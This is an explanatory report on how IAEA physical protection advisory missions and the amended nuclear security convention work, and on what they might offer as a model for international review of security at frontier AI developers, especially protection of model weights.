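# IAEA nuclear security advisory missions as a model for international review of AI lab security

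## What do IAEA security missions do, and why compare AI developers with nuclear sites?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body for nuclear energy within the United Nations system, runs the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). When a government requests a mission, the agency sends a small team of foreign specialists to review how well the state protects its nuclear and other radioactive material against theft and sabotage. The team gives the government a confidential report of recommendations, and the government decides which to follow.

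Bangladesh hosted its second mission from 30 November to 11 December 2025, after a first in 2009. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported a team of eight: one IAEA staff member and one expert each from Australia, the Czech Republic, France, the Netherlands, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Richard Peake of the British nuclear regulator led the team. The Russian member was Dmitry Bokov, head of the special security department at Rostechnadzor, the Russian regulator (Rostechnadzor, 2025). The team visited a research reactor and the Rooppur power plant, where two Russian-designed reactors were under construction. It also met the science ministry, the national regulator, the plant's future operator and the Bangladesh Army.

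The eight gave their specific recommendations to the government, and outsiders learned only the outline of their conclusions. The team praised the commitment and openness of the agencies and operators, observed that parts of the country's regulatory framework were at an early stage of implementation, and stressed the need to build a trained workforce. World Nuclear News reported in *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy* (2026) that Rooppur's first reactor supplied electricity to the grid on 17 November 2026. The team had no power to delay that date.

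The IAEA was founded in 1957 and is based in Vienna. Its statutory purpose is to spread the peaceful benefits of atomic energy. National regulators, not the IAEA, license power plants. The agency publishes standards and guidance, trains people, inspects under treaties, and offers its member states more than 30 kinds of review and advice, which are easy to confuse with one another.

### Safety, safeguards and security

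Nuclear safety is about accidents, such as a cable catching fire or an operator misreading a gauge, and safety reviewers check whether the plant can cope with them. In August 2025, three months before the security team arrived, a different IAEA team spent more than two weeks at Rooppur assessing whether the operator was ready to run the first reactor. The team reviewed areas including maintenance, radiation protection, chemistry and emergency preparedness. Its main advice was to improve fire prevention and response, tighten the supervision of plant operations, and look after equipment better during commissioning (IAEA, 2025).

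Safeguards deal with the possibility that the state itself is cheating. Governments accept them in binding agreements, and IAEA inspectors then check that nuclear material has not been diverted from power stations and laboratories to weapons. *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that inspectors verify whether a state's declarations about its material are correct and complete. The aim is to detect diversion early enough to matter, and to deter it through the risk of early detection. Inspectors cannot simply take the host government's word, because that government is the party under suspicion.

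Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving nuclear or radioactive material. The state defends against third parties such as thieves, armed groups, hackers and disloyal employees. IPPAS missions give advice on nuclear security. The programme is named after physical protection, the part of nuclear security that guards material and facilities against theft and sabotage, but its missions now also cover computer security. This kind of security advice is the only IAEA work that the comparison with AI concerns.

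The three fields overlap in practice. Safety and security both depend on a competent regulator and a sound licensing system, and a saboteur may try to cause the same release of radiation that safety engineers work to prevent. Some measures belong to only one field, such as vetting employees for trustworthiness, which is part of security. But the fields differ in who might do wrong, and this strongly affects what sort of visit makes sense. A government that asks for help against thieves usually wants what its visitors want, so a cooperative review is at least plausible. With safeguards, the interests of host and visitor may be directly opposed.

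The security treaties also have no verification mechanism like the one in safeguards, and their provisions on sharing information are weaker than those in the safety treaties, as Stephan Bayer points out in *IPPAS Missions*. Bayer, of the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, has served on and led IPPAS teams and organised Australia's own missions. The main security treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which its parties amended in 2005. Bangladesh accepted the amended version in 2017. Bayer regards the voluntary missions as invaluable for a state that wants an independent opinion on how well it is carrying out the treaty.

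### Advice, inspection and enforcement

An advisory review is an expert assessment that ends in advice the host may decline. The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014) state that a mission is "not a regulatory inspection or an audit against set codes and standards". The host agrees the scope beforehand and chooses how much sensitive information to reveal. Afterwards the agency strongly encourages the host to carry out the recommendations but cannot compel it to. But under the same guidelines, the experts "can and should be judgmental" when they measure the state's arrangements against treaties and international guidance.

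An inspector checks compliance with binding rules and has a right to see the evidence. Many IPPAS experts are inspectors in their own countries, but Bayer says that on a mission they should accept the host's information at face value. Suppose a site manager states that armed guards can reach the storage vault within a few minutes. A national inspector might order a drill and time it, while an IPPAS expert starts from the manager's figure. The host can also choose not to disclose that figure.

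Enforcement power is the legal authority to compel access, order changes or impose penalties. A national regulator commonly has all three powers, because an operator needs its licence to stay in business. An inspector may have only some of them. For example, IAEA safeguards inspectors have rights of access under binding agreements but cannot fine a government. Serious breaches go to the agency's governing board, which can refer them to the UN Security Council. IPPAS teams have no enforcement power.

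Assurance means justified confidence, given to someone outside the host, that protection is adequate. A neighbouring government gets assurance from foreign experts' visit to a plant only if the experts saw enough to judge its protection and the government has a reliable way of learning their judgement. Just hearing that the visit took place might calm the government, but it wouldn't justify confidence. The IAEA (2015) promises "credible assurances" from safeguards and bases that promise on independent verification.

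The IAEA is more modest about its security missions. It warns in its guidelines that a team may have neither the time nor the access to assess whether a site's protection would actually work. The team may not see the design basis threat (the state's description of the attackers a facility must be able to withstand) or the figures for how long barriers delay an intruder and how quickly guards respond. It reviews how the host tests its own defences and suggests improvements, which is useful but falls well short of certifying that the defences would hold.

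### What there is to steal from an AI developer

A modern AI model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Developers set up a network of simple calculations, feed it enormous quantities of text and other data, and use a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. A computer with the weights and the network's design can run the model, so anyone who copies the weights gets most of what the developer paid for.

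A stolen copy of a model's weights is attractive because making a model costs far more than running one. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that period cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words. At that rate, the GPT-4 training bill would pay for more than 11 trillion words of output. These figures are for old models, but the gap matters more than the exact amounts. A thief skips the data collection, the research and the training run, and needs only the network's design, which it may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model.

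A developer also cannot control how a stolen copy of its model is used. A company that offers its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. It can do none of this with a stolen copy on someone else's machines, and it has no practical way of getting the copy back. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model among the most capable of its time, from Meta, and arguably a second, from the French developer Mistral.

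RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard than the alternatives. An engineer can memorise a network's design, and much training data comes from public sources. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so a security team can look for large unauthorised transfers. Access can also be restricted, because few of the people who use a model at work need to read the whole file.

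Two related problems fall outside this. The first is that some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which leaves nothing to protect. The second is distillation, in which a rival questions a model at length and trains its own model on the answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had accused China-based companies of doing this to American models. Distillation needs only the model's outputs, so even a perfectly guarded weights file would not prevent it.

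### Why another government might care

Developers have always had commercial reasons to protect their models. The public interest in protecting them is more recent and is strongest for frontier AI developers, the companies or state bodies that train models at or near the leading edge of capability. Their governments already treat model security as an espionage problem. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, reported testimony from former officials that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology.

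Governments elsewhere also have reasons to worry, though less obvious ones. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find software flaws and write malicious code. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, noted that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Chen's complaint was about what the models can do, not how well their owners guard them, but the first worry leads fairly naturally to the second. A model that troubles China when it is run by an American company that monitors its customers would presumably trouble it more if a criminal group stole a copy. China would then have an interest in locks and access controls in California, over which it has no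 authority.

Some governments may not want every developer to be secure. A government that hopes to steal the weights itself would prefer weak security, at least until somebody else got in. Its ideal would be a developer secure against everyone but its own spies, which no honest reviewer could recommend. The case for a shared interest is therefore strongest for thefts by groups that no government controls, and weakest for espionage between rival states.

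Nuclear sites present other countries with a similar problem. Stolen material can cross a border, and so can radiation from a sabotaged reactor, but the state where the site stands is responsible for guarding it and has good reasons to keep the details secret. IPPAS missions give foreign experts a limited look inside while leaving the host in control, which makes them worth comparing with a possible review of AI developers. This comparison is much narrower than the familiar one between AI and nuclear weapons. It assumes only that the theft of model weights could harm people abroad, even if the weights are less dangerous than a bomb, and that those people's governments cannot check the protection themselves.

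### The two jobs of a review

One possible purpose of an outside review is to help the host improve. Experts who have seen many sites can spot weaknesses that staff no longer notice, and can pass on methods that have worked elsewhere. Secrecy mostly helps here, because a host will speak more freely about a broken alarm, or an AI developer about a badly protected server, if the admission stays confidential. The review succeeds if the host fixes the fault, even if nobody else hears of it.

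The other job is to give outsiders assurance, which the same secrecy makes harder. Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant (2016), in *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews*, count confidence among neighbouring countries and the public as an important objective of a broad system of peer review, and argue that it requires substantive information. They found that the usual press release gave a mission's dates and its leader's name, but none of its findings. They suggest that findings about a state's laws and regulations, which are seldom sensitive, could often be shared more widely, while details of particular sites should stay protected. Readers would still not learn whether a particular site could withstand an attack.

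AI developers already face demands for assurance about their security. In December 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that reviews had placed both companies too low on RAND's five-level security scale to keep out skilled state hackers. Anthropic disputed the characterisation, saying RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. An invited team could answer that objection because the company would have given it access. Whether a foreign government learned anything from the visit would depend on how much the company showed the team and how much of the team's judgement it then allowed to be shared.

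## What does the amended Convention require, and who checks compliance?

An outside reviewer needs a standard to measure a host against, and in nuclear security the first such standard is a treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. States adopted it in October 1979, and it entered into force in February 1987. Its original standards of protection applied only to civilian nuclear material in international transport, which the treaty defines as the journey from the shipper's facility in one country to the receiver's facility in another. The treaty set no standard for the fences and guards around the material after it arrived.

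The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) traces this narrow scope to the negotiations, where states held that protecting nuclear material within their borders was a domestic matter. They did agree to make theft of the material a crime, prosecute or extradite suspects, and help one another recover stolen material.

### How the treaty came to cover sites

The idea of amending the Convention dates to 1999, according to an IAEA article reposted by Kearney (2014) in *Securing Nuclear Materials*. NTI credits the attacks of 11 September 2001 with starting the process, but they more likely gave urgency to a discussion already under way. Derechos Human Rights' copy of the *Final Act*, the amending conference's official record, shows that the next steps were slow. In July 2004 the IAEA's director general circulated a proposal from Austria and 24 other states. By January 2005, 55 parties, a majority, had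 asked for a conference. The conference adopted the amendment in Vienna on 8 July 2005.

The amendment added "and Nuclear Facilities" to the treaty's title and extended its standards of protection to those facilities and to civilian material in domestic use, storage and transport. It also added sabotage, meaning a deliberate act against a facility or material that could endanger people or the environment through radiation. The treaty now covers a truck bombing at a reactor, for example, even if nothing is stolen. A state that suffers sabotage must take steps to warn the countries it thinks the radiation will reach.

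The amendment then took almost eleven years to enter into force. Two-thirds of the parties had to ratify it, and under Article 20 that total includes states that joined the Convention after the conference. If 55 states were a majority in January 2005, there were at most 109 parties, and 73 ratifications would have been enough. But more states kept joining the original Convention, and by 2016 the requirement had risen to 102. According to the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, the 73rd ratification came in February 2014. The rising threshold therefore delayed entry into force by about two years at most, and the rest of the wait was due to slow ratification.

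Much of the work of bringing the amendment into force took place within individual states. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2009), presented to Parliament four years after the amendment was adopted, noted that the United Kingdom had not yet ratified it. The United Kingdom did so in April 2010. The United States ratified in July 2015, after Congress had passed the necessary legislation. Leaders at the 2012 Nuclear Security Summit in Seoul wanted the amendment in force by 2014, but the IAEA's status list, *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2015), showed only 88 ratifications in September 2015. Twelve more states ratified between February and April 2016, around the time of the last summit, held in Washington. *CPPNM Amendment to Enter Into Force Next Month* (Tabirian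 2016) reported that Nicaragua's ratification met the requirement for entry into force. The amendment took effect on 8 May 2016.

### Article 2A and the twelve principles

Most of the new duties are in Article 2A. The consolidated text in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2019) requires each party to "establish, implement and maintain an appropriate physical protection regime". The regime is meant to protect material against theft, find and recover missing material quickly, protect material and sites against sabotage, and limit the radiological consequences of sabotage. The state must pass laws for this purpose and name an authority to carry them out. It must also apply twelve Fundamental Principles, lettered A to L.

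| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| A. Responsibility of the state | The state answers entirely for protection within its borders |
| B. International transport | The state stays responsible for a shipment until it properly hands that responsibility to another state |
| C. Legislative and regulatory framework | Laws that set requirements, license operators, provide for inspections and punish breaches |
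| D. Competent authority | A regulator with enough power, skill, staff and money, independent of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy |
| E. Licence holders | Operators and shippers bear the prime responsibility for putting protection in place |
| F. Security culture | Every organisation involved gives due priority to security |
| G. Threat | Protection follows the state's current evaluation of the threat |
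| H. Graded approach | Requirements rise with the attractiveness of the material and the harm that theft or sabotage could do |
| I. Defence in depth | An attacker has to get through several layers of protection |
| J. Quality assurance | Programmes that give confidence that protection meets the requirements |
| K. Contingency plans | Operators and authorities prepare and rehearse their response to theft and sabotage |
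| L. Confidentiality | Rules against disclosing information that could compromise protection |

Principle D, for example, can mean reorganising part of a government, which may be harder than improving a site's physical security. Suppose that a country's atomic energy commission runs its only research reactor, campaigns for a first power plant and also supervises the reactor's guards. If the commission's supervisors find the reactor's fence inadequate, they have to report a failure by their own employer, and the money for a new fence comes out of the same budget as the research. Under Principle D, the government should effectively separate these functions. In practice that probably means having a regulator with its own legal powers and funds, whose head does not answer to the person trying to get the power plant built.

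The country may have only a dozen nuclear specialists, most of them at the commission. Its government could cite this shortage under Article 2A, which requires parties to apply the principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". The treaty does not define what is practicable or appoint anyone to decide, so the government initially decides for itself whether the shortage justifies falling short of the principles.

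Belgium went further when it ratified in 2013, declaring that it reads the principles as guidelines for carrying out the rest of Article 2A, not as legal obligations in themselves. The wording partly supports this reading, since most of the principles use "should". But the sentence that introduces them uses "shall", and a government that ignored a principle without any reason would have trouble reconciling that with the text. Belgium still accepts that the duties to have a protection regime, laws and a competent authority are binding.

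The amended Convention does not apply to material that a state uses or keeps for military purposes, or to a facility containing such material. The preamble records only an understanding that military material receives, and will go on receiving, "stringent physical protection". This exclusion covers a large amount of material. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) puts the world's uranium and plutonium of concern at hundreds of tons in 22 countries, across weapons and civilian programmes. A state may also exempt civilian material that it reasonably decides is too unattractive or harmless to need the full regime, although it should still manage that material prudently.

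### Who checks the state?

Principle C of the amended Convention calls for each state to have its own inspectors, who check whether operators are meeting the conditions of their licences. Nobody has the job of checking the state. None of the treaty's 28 articles creates an international inspectorate or gives the IAEA a right to enter a site, and NTI notes in its summary that the treaty "does not provide for inspections". The IAEA's director general is the depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records and convenes its conferences. The agency also passes on messages between governments and offers guidance to those that want it.

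The duty to seek guidance is weaker for sites than for shipments. Under Article 5, parties "shall" consult one another, as appropriate, about protecting material in international transport, but they "may" consult about their national systems. An IPPAS mission falls under the second provision, so a party that never invites one breaks no rule. Some states did make a political pledge in 2014 to accept peer reviews.

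Other articles provide limited verification. Article 14 requires each party to inform the depositary of the laws and regulations that give effect to the treaty, and the depositary passes this information to all the other parties. Other governments can therefore learn that a law exists, but not whether anyone follows it. Some parties are slow to report. Oman accepted the amendment in June 2022 but, according to NTI, had not submitted its implementing legislation by February 2025. The treaty sets no penalty for such delays.

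Article 6 limits what else outsiders can find out. A party need not provide information that its national law forbids it to share or that would jeopardise its security. If it shares something in confidence, the receiving state must protect it and may pass it to third parties only with consent. The original article, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), had no such rule on consent. The amendment therefore widened what states must protect and tightened the secrecy around how they do it. There is good reason for this secrecy, since a list of weak points would help a thief, but it leaves other states with less information than the breadth of the obligations might suggest.

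A party that suspects another of neglect can raise a dispute under Article 17. The two must first negotiate or try other peaceful means. If that fails, either can ask for arbitration or take the case to the International Court of Justice. But a state may opt out of both when it joins, and NTI lists China, France, Israel, Pakistan and Russia, all of which have nuclear weapons, among the states that have done so. Pakistan also declared that the treaty gives no basis for any action that impinges on its sovereign rights unless the treaty specifically provides for that action. Even against a state that had accepted the court's jurisdiction, a complainant would need evidence of poor security, which Article 6 allows the other side to withhold.

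Governments have accepted more scrutiny than this in nuclear safety. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a separate treaty to prevent accidents at civilian power plants, requires each party to report on how it is carrying out the treaty and to submit that report to the other parties for review. Nuclear Engineering International calls this the treaty's main innovation. For the 2026 review meeting, parties had to file reports by September 2025, receive written questions by December and answer them by March, according to a report on the meeting in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. Thirteen parties filed nothing, but the requirement at least shows which parties have not complied. The amended Convention has no equivalent procedure for national reports.

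### Recommendations, guidance and the IPPAS yardstick

The principles are too general to settle how high a fence should be or how often guards should train, so states turn to IAEA publications for more detail. The main one on physical protection is INFCIRC/225/Revision 5 (INFCIRC is short for "information circular"). The agency issued it in 2011, its first update after the September 2001 attacks. It is one of three sets of recommendations, which rank below a short statement of fundamentals and above more practical guides. None of these documents binds a state in itself, and the treaty's preamble recognises only that such recommendations can provide guidance. A government can make them binding at home by writing them into its regulations.

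Principle G states only that protection should follow the state's current evaluation of the threat. A regulator then has to decide how many attackers to plan for, what weapons they might carry and whether an employee might help them, and write up the answers as a design basis threat. The IAEA teaches officials how to do this. Its *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) records an international workshop on the subject in Pakistan in December 2024 and national ones in countries including Sri Lanka, Moldova and Cameroon.

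The recommendations are also easier to change than the treaty, because no parliament has to ratify a revision. A committee approves each draft before it goes to member states for comment and again before publication. In April and May 2025 the IAEA held meetings on revising INFCIRC/225, and it was reviewing the fundamentals and the two other sets of recommendations in the same period.

IPPAS teams assess states against both the amended Convention and the IAEA's recommendations, whereas reviewers of AI developers would have no such treaty to work from. In late 2024 a team spent two weeks in Rwanda reviewing how the country had implemented physical protection since accepting the amendment in 2021. Missions to the United Arab Emirates in 2016 and to France and Switzerland in 2018 also reviewed how those states were implementing the amendment. Because teams also apply the recommendations, they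 can comment on matters that the treaty leaves vague. For example, a team may tell a host that its regulator lacks independence even if the host's lawyers have concluded, as Belgium's did, that the principle on independence is not binding.

Missions partly make up for the missing verification mechanism, as Bayer argues, because they give the host an independent opinion on its compliance. Other parties gain much less, since the host controls the scope and the report. Coverage is also limited, as the IAEA completed only five IPPAS missions in the year to June 2025. At that rate, one visit to each state that has accepted the amendment would take about 27 years.

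### Members, absentees and the next conference

The amended Convention had 138 parties in the first half of 2026, counting Euratom, the European atomic energy organisation. Mongolia was the latest to join, in April 2025. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists 30 of the parties as operating at least one nuclear power plant, and Bangladesh has since started up its own. When the amendment entered into force, 50 parties to the original Convention had not accepted it, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force*. By October 2025 that number had fallen to 27, based on figures in Energy Jobline's *Marking a Milestone* (2025), a reprint of an IAEA article.

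Iran, Egypt and North Korea are not parties to the amendment. Iran has a power reactor at Bushehr, Egypt is building its first nuclear power plant, and North Korea has nuclear weapons. If North Korea joined, it would have to protect its civilian material, but the amendment would not cover its weapons programme.

Article 16 required a conference five years after entry into force to review how the treaty was working and whether it was still adequate. The parties met in Vienna from 28 March to 1 April 2022, a few weeks after Russian forces had seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. The American delegate, Bonnie Jenkins, condemned Russia's conduct at Ukrainian nuclear sites as "brazen and irresponsible". But the amended Convention does not govern the actions of armed forces in a conflict where the laws of war apply, so the seizure fell largely outside it. The parties compared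 their experience of implementing the treaty, issued outcome documents and left the text unchanged.

Later conferences take place only if a majority of parties request one, and they must be at least five years apart. The IAEA has scheduled the second for April 2027, again in Vienna, and had begun preparing for it by mid-2025. In the meantime, officials from the parties meet each year, and the agency runs regional workshops to persuade more states to join. In March 2026 the European Union welcomed the preparations in a statement to the IAEA's governing board (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 3*, 2026). It also urged all states to join and warned of a significant funding shortfall in parts of the agency's nuclear security work. The statement did not call for inspections. Adding them to the treaty would require another amendment, which would have to be adopted by a two-thirds vote and ratified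 by two-thirds of the parties, which now number about 165.

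## What happens in an IPPAS mission, from request to follow-up?

The amended Convention gives nobody the job of checking a state, so an IPPAS mission starts only when a government asks for one. The mission then follows guidelines that the IAEA issued in November 2014 to replace its first edition of 1999. The main contributors were IAEA staff and specialists from eight European and North American countries. The guidelines are mainly for the experts who go on missions, to keep one mission consistent with the next, but any government can read the same text of about 230 pages before deciding whether to invite a team. In 2023, *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*, an IAEA brochure marking the hundredth mission, still referred governments to this edition.

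The process usually takes nine to twelve months from the formal request to the final report. The team spends only about two weeks of that time in the country.

### Request and preparation

An interested government can first meet an IAEA official or ask for a workshop on how missions work. To request a mission, it writes to the agency's Division of Nuclear Security through its diplomatic mission to the IAEA and names a contact person. The guidelines include a model letter. The agency then appoints a staff member as technical officer to organise the visit, and chooses a team leader with the host's consent.

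About three to four months before the mission, the technical officer and the team leader travel to the host country for a preparatory meeting with the regulator, other government bodies and the sites concerned. They settle what the mission will cover, which sites the team will visit, whom it will interview, who will serve on it and how everyone will protect the notes and the report. Before the other experts arrive, the host and the agency have therefore agreed on most of the limits to what the team can learn. The IAEA brochure gives a looser timetable, with three to six months between the request and the preparatory meeting and another four to eight before the mission.

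At least a month before the visit, the host sends the team a package of documents in English. It covers the laws and regulations on nuclear security, the division of responsibilities within the government, the regulator's structure and staffing, and its practices in licensing, inspection and enforcement. The package contains nothing confidential, and it describes sites using only information that the public could find. The host may choose to share sensitive material during the visit. It also provides interpreters, transport within the country and a room where the team can talk in reasonable privacy. Hiroyuki Sugawara of Japan's nuclear regulator, whose country hosted a mission in 2015, mentions the preparation time and effort in the brochure, but he considers the experience valuable.

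The IAEA encourages hosts to prepare answers to the specimen questions in the guidelines, and suggests that they might assess themselves before the team comes. A site that knows the questions in advance could fix problems just for the visit. This matters less for an advisory mission than for an inspection looking for violations, because a government that finds and fixes a fault while preparing has already had some of the benefit. But outsiders should be wary of assuming that what the team sees is typical.

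### Five modules and a planned sixth

The guidelines divide the subject into five modules, and the host picks the ones it wants.

| Module | What the team reviews |
|---|---|
| 1. National review | Laws, the regulator, licensing, threat assessment, coordination between agencies, and plans for responding to an attack |
| 2. Nuclear facility | Security management at a site, the vetting and training of staff, and the means of detecting, delaying and stopping intruders |
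| 3. Transport | The same subjects for nuclear material on the move, including the security plan for a shipment |
| 4. Radioactive material | The security of other radioactive material, such as sources used in medicine and industry, from national law down to sites and transport |
| 5. Computer security | National policy and site-level protection for sensitive information and for computer systems that support physical protection |

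The IAEA recommends that a country with nuclear material start with the national review. A government planning its first power plant may want only that review for now. A country that has radioactive material only in hospitals, mines and farms can choose modules 4 and 5, because module 4 includes its own review of laws and transport. A country with reactors and fuel plants may ask for all five modules, in one mission or over several. This flexibility makes the service useful to very different countries, but it also lets a government leave out the area where it expects the worst findings.

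IPPAS teams have tended to try out new subjects before the agency formally added them to the programme. A team first looked at radioactive sources in Ghana in 2007, and teams did the same in five more countries over the next two years, but the agency added a module on the subject only in November 2014. The process was faster for computer security. The agency began work on a module in 2011, a team reviewed the subject in the United Kingdom later that year, and the module was ready in 2012.

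The sixth module, on nuclear material accounting and control, was still in development in May 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025). Accounting means keeping exact records of how much material a site holds and where, and comparing them with what is there. An employee who takes a few grams at a time may never set off an alarm, but good accounts can reveal the loss. The new module would treat these records, which safeguards inspectors use to check on the state, as a defence against theft.

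### The computer security module

Model weights are files on computers, so this module is the part of IPPAS closest to an AI developer's problem. It focuses on systems related to physical protection and on those that create, process or store sensitive nuclear information. The IAEA describes it as "not intended to be a comprehensive review of the facility's computer security".

The systems of concern include alarms, cameras, badge readers, the inventory of nuclear material, the guards' communications and the database of security clearances. An intruder who can alter the badge database may be able to get through the gate with a working pass. The guidelines distinguish three aims an attacker might have: collecting information for a later attack, disabling or taking over computers crucial to security or safety, and combining a computer attack with a physical break-in.

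At the national level, the experts ask whether the design basis threat includes cyberattacks or whether the state has a separate one for them. They ask what the regulator requires of operators, how often its inspectors check computer security, and what training those inspectors have. They also ask how a site reports an attack, who helps it respond, and whether the state rehearses any of this.

At a site, four topics run through the whole review: risk management, security culture, the management of staff, and the graded approach (stronger protection where a compromise would do more harm). The module then divides the rest of the subject into ten areas, from written policy to recovery after an attack. For each area the guidelines give an objective, a list of documents to request and a set of specimen questions. The questions can be very practical:

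- Do the computers in the inventory match the ones in the rooms?
- Who can reach the systems remotely, how often and why?
- Who holds the encryption keys?
- Does the operator cancel the accounts of dismissed staff immediately?
- What tests do suppliers' products go through at the factory and after installation?
- How often does anyone practise restoring a system from its backups?

The team may request documents such as network diagrams, firewall rules, lists of wireless access points and records of past intrusions. These would be at least as useful to a thief as to the team, so the host may withhold some of them. The team then has to rely more on interviews.

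The IAEA brochure describes some good practices that teams have found, without naming the countries. One site moves data in and out of its isolated networks only on memory sticks reserved for that purpose. A power plant has built a test copy of its digital systems that staff can attack aggressively without endangering the real ones. Elsewhere, the computer security team takes part in every purchase of physical protection equipment.

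Parts of the module are dated, such as the questions about modems and password-protected screen savers, but experts may ask additional questions. The IAEA has also published newer computer security guides, which treat computer security as a branch of information security, according to *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*.

### How the agency and the host choose the team

A team has a leader and at least three other experts, according to the IAEA's *Peer Review Service*, a short description of the missions. The team in Bangladesh had eight members. The agency looks for a mix of expertise that suits the chosen modules, in areas such as nuclear law, regulation, guard forces, transport or computer security. It prefers a leader who has served on an earlier mission. Governments nominate candidates, and the IAEA trains potential members in how missions work. An expert sets aside about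 three weeks for preparation, the visit and the writing.

The agency also tries to include people from countries that regulate differently. An expert from a country where police guard power plants will notice different things from one used to private guards, and a mixed team is less likely to treat one country's system as the only correct one.

The host has to approve every member of the team. The agency sends it details of each candidate's expertise and experience, and issues official invitations only after the host has formally agreed. The programme probably couldn't work otherwise, because few governments would show their defences to strangers they had no say in choosing. Once the team is in place, all its members count as equally trustworthy, which presumably means that the host should not show a document to one expert and hide it from another. The drawback of the right of approval is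 that a host could turn down an expert with a reputation for severity, or everyone from a rival state, although it can't simply appoint its friends because the agency proposes the candidates.

### Ten working days

The visit typically lasts ten working days. It begins with a private briefing for the team and an opening meeting where the host describes its nuclear programme and security arrangements. The experts then collect information from documents, interviews and direct observation.

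Documents show how the host intends its system to work. In interviews, officials and site staff explain how they apply the rules and clarify points the documents leave open. The guidelines call the interviews "possibly the most important part" of a mission and warn the experts against turning them into an interrogation or a test. The experts also observe part of what happens in practice. They may look at barriers and alarms and, if the host agrees, watch an emergency exercise or an inspection by the national regulator.

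The experts can still compare the three sources while following Bayer's advice to accept the host's information at face value. Under the guidelines, they are expected to use interviews to confirm or refute what they have observed on site. If a written procedure requires two people to open a storage room and an expert sees one person do it alone, the team can ask about the difference. But the team has no power to search for other cases, and the host has agreed beforehand where the team will go.

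Team members meet every day to share concerns and decide what they still need to find out. Each writes technical notes on an assigned area, and all the others review them. A technical writer may join at the end of the first week to help turn the notes into a draft report. The leader's task is to bring the team to a consensus on its findings, so an expert who disagrees probably has to persuade the others or give way.

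### Recommendations, suggestions and good practices

A recommendation is advice on an improvement the host should make. It must be specific and realistic, and it must be based on the amended Convention, the security provisions of the IAEA's code of conduct for radioactive sources, or one of the two highest levels of the agency's guidance, the fundamentals and the recommendations. (The agency uses "recommendations" for both that second level of guidance and the advice a team gives.)

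A suggestion can be based on weaker grounds, either good practice in other countries or the IAEA's more detailed implementing and technical guides. It might be a better way to do something the host already does acceptably. A good practice is an arrangement that goes beyond current international obligations and IAEA recommendations and that the team thinks other countries should copy.

These rules stop experts from presenting their own preferences, or their own country's practices, as international requirements. They also make the label on a finding depend partly on what governments have agreed in writing, so an expert who thinks a weakness is dangerous may have only a technical guide to cite.

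The computer security module, for example, rests mainly on a single sentence in the recommendations, which calls for protecting the computers used for physical protection, safety and material accounting against compromise, in line with the threat assessment. The detailed questions come from technical guides, general computer security standards and industry practice. To recommend a particular control, an expert therefore has to connect it to that broad sentence or to an equally general one, such as the rule that limits sensitive information to people who need it. Otherwise the expert can only suggest it. A later IAEA guide, *Computer Security for Nuclear Security*, offers supplementary text at the level of recommendations until the agency finishes revising the originals. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) identifies parts of the physical protection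 recommendations that need to change.

### What the team may be unable to judge

A site's ability to stop an attack depends partly on whether its barriers can delay intruders, after the first alarm, for longer than the guards take to arrive. An IPPAS team can't judge this without knowing both times, and it can't tell whether the site has prepared for the right intruders without knowing the design basis threat. The IAEA warns that a team may never see these details.

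The team can still review how the host tests itself. For example, it can ask whether the site has timed its guards in a drill and compared the result with the delay that the barriers provide. Likewise, the experts can establish whether the host wrote its design basis threat through a systematic process without reading it.

In the computer security module, the experts ask whether the site carries out simulated attacks and what those attacks cover. The guidelines don't list attacking the systems among the experts' own methods. Several of the module's objectives are to verify that measures exist, such as a process for detecting covert intrusions, but a site can have such a process and still miss a skilled intruder.

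Reviewing the process is still useful. A site that never tests its defences has little idea whether they work, and an experienced visitor can recognise a badly designed test without seeing the classified results. But a sound process can give a wrong answer if it starts from a wrong assumption. For example, a plant might carefully test its defences against three hypothetical attackers and pass every time, when it should expect ten. A team that has seen only the testing procedure could reasonably praise it.

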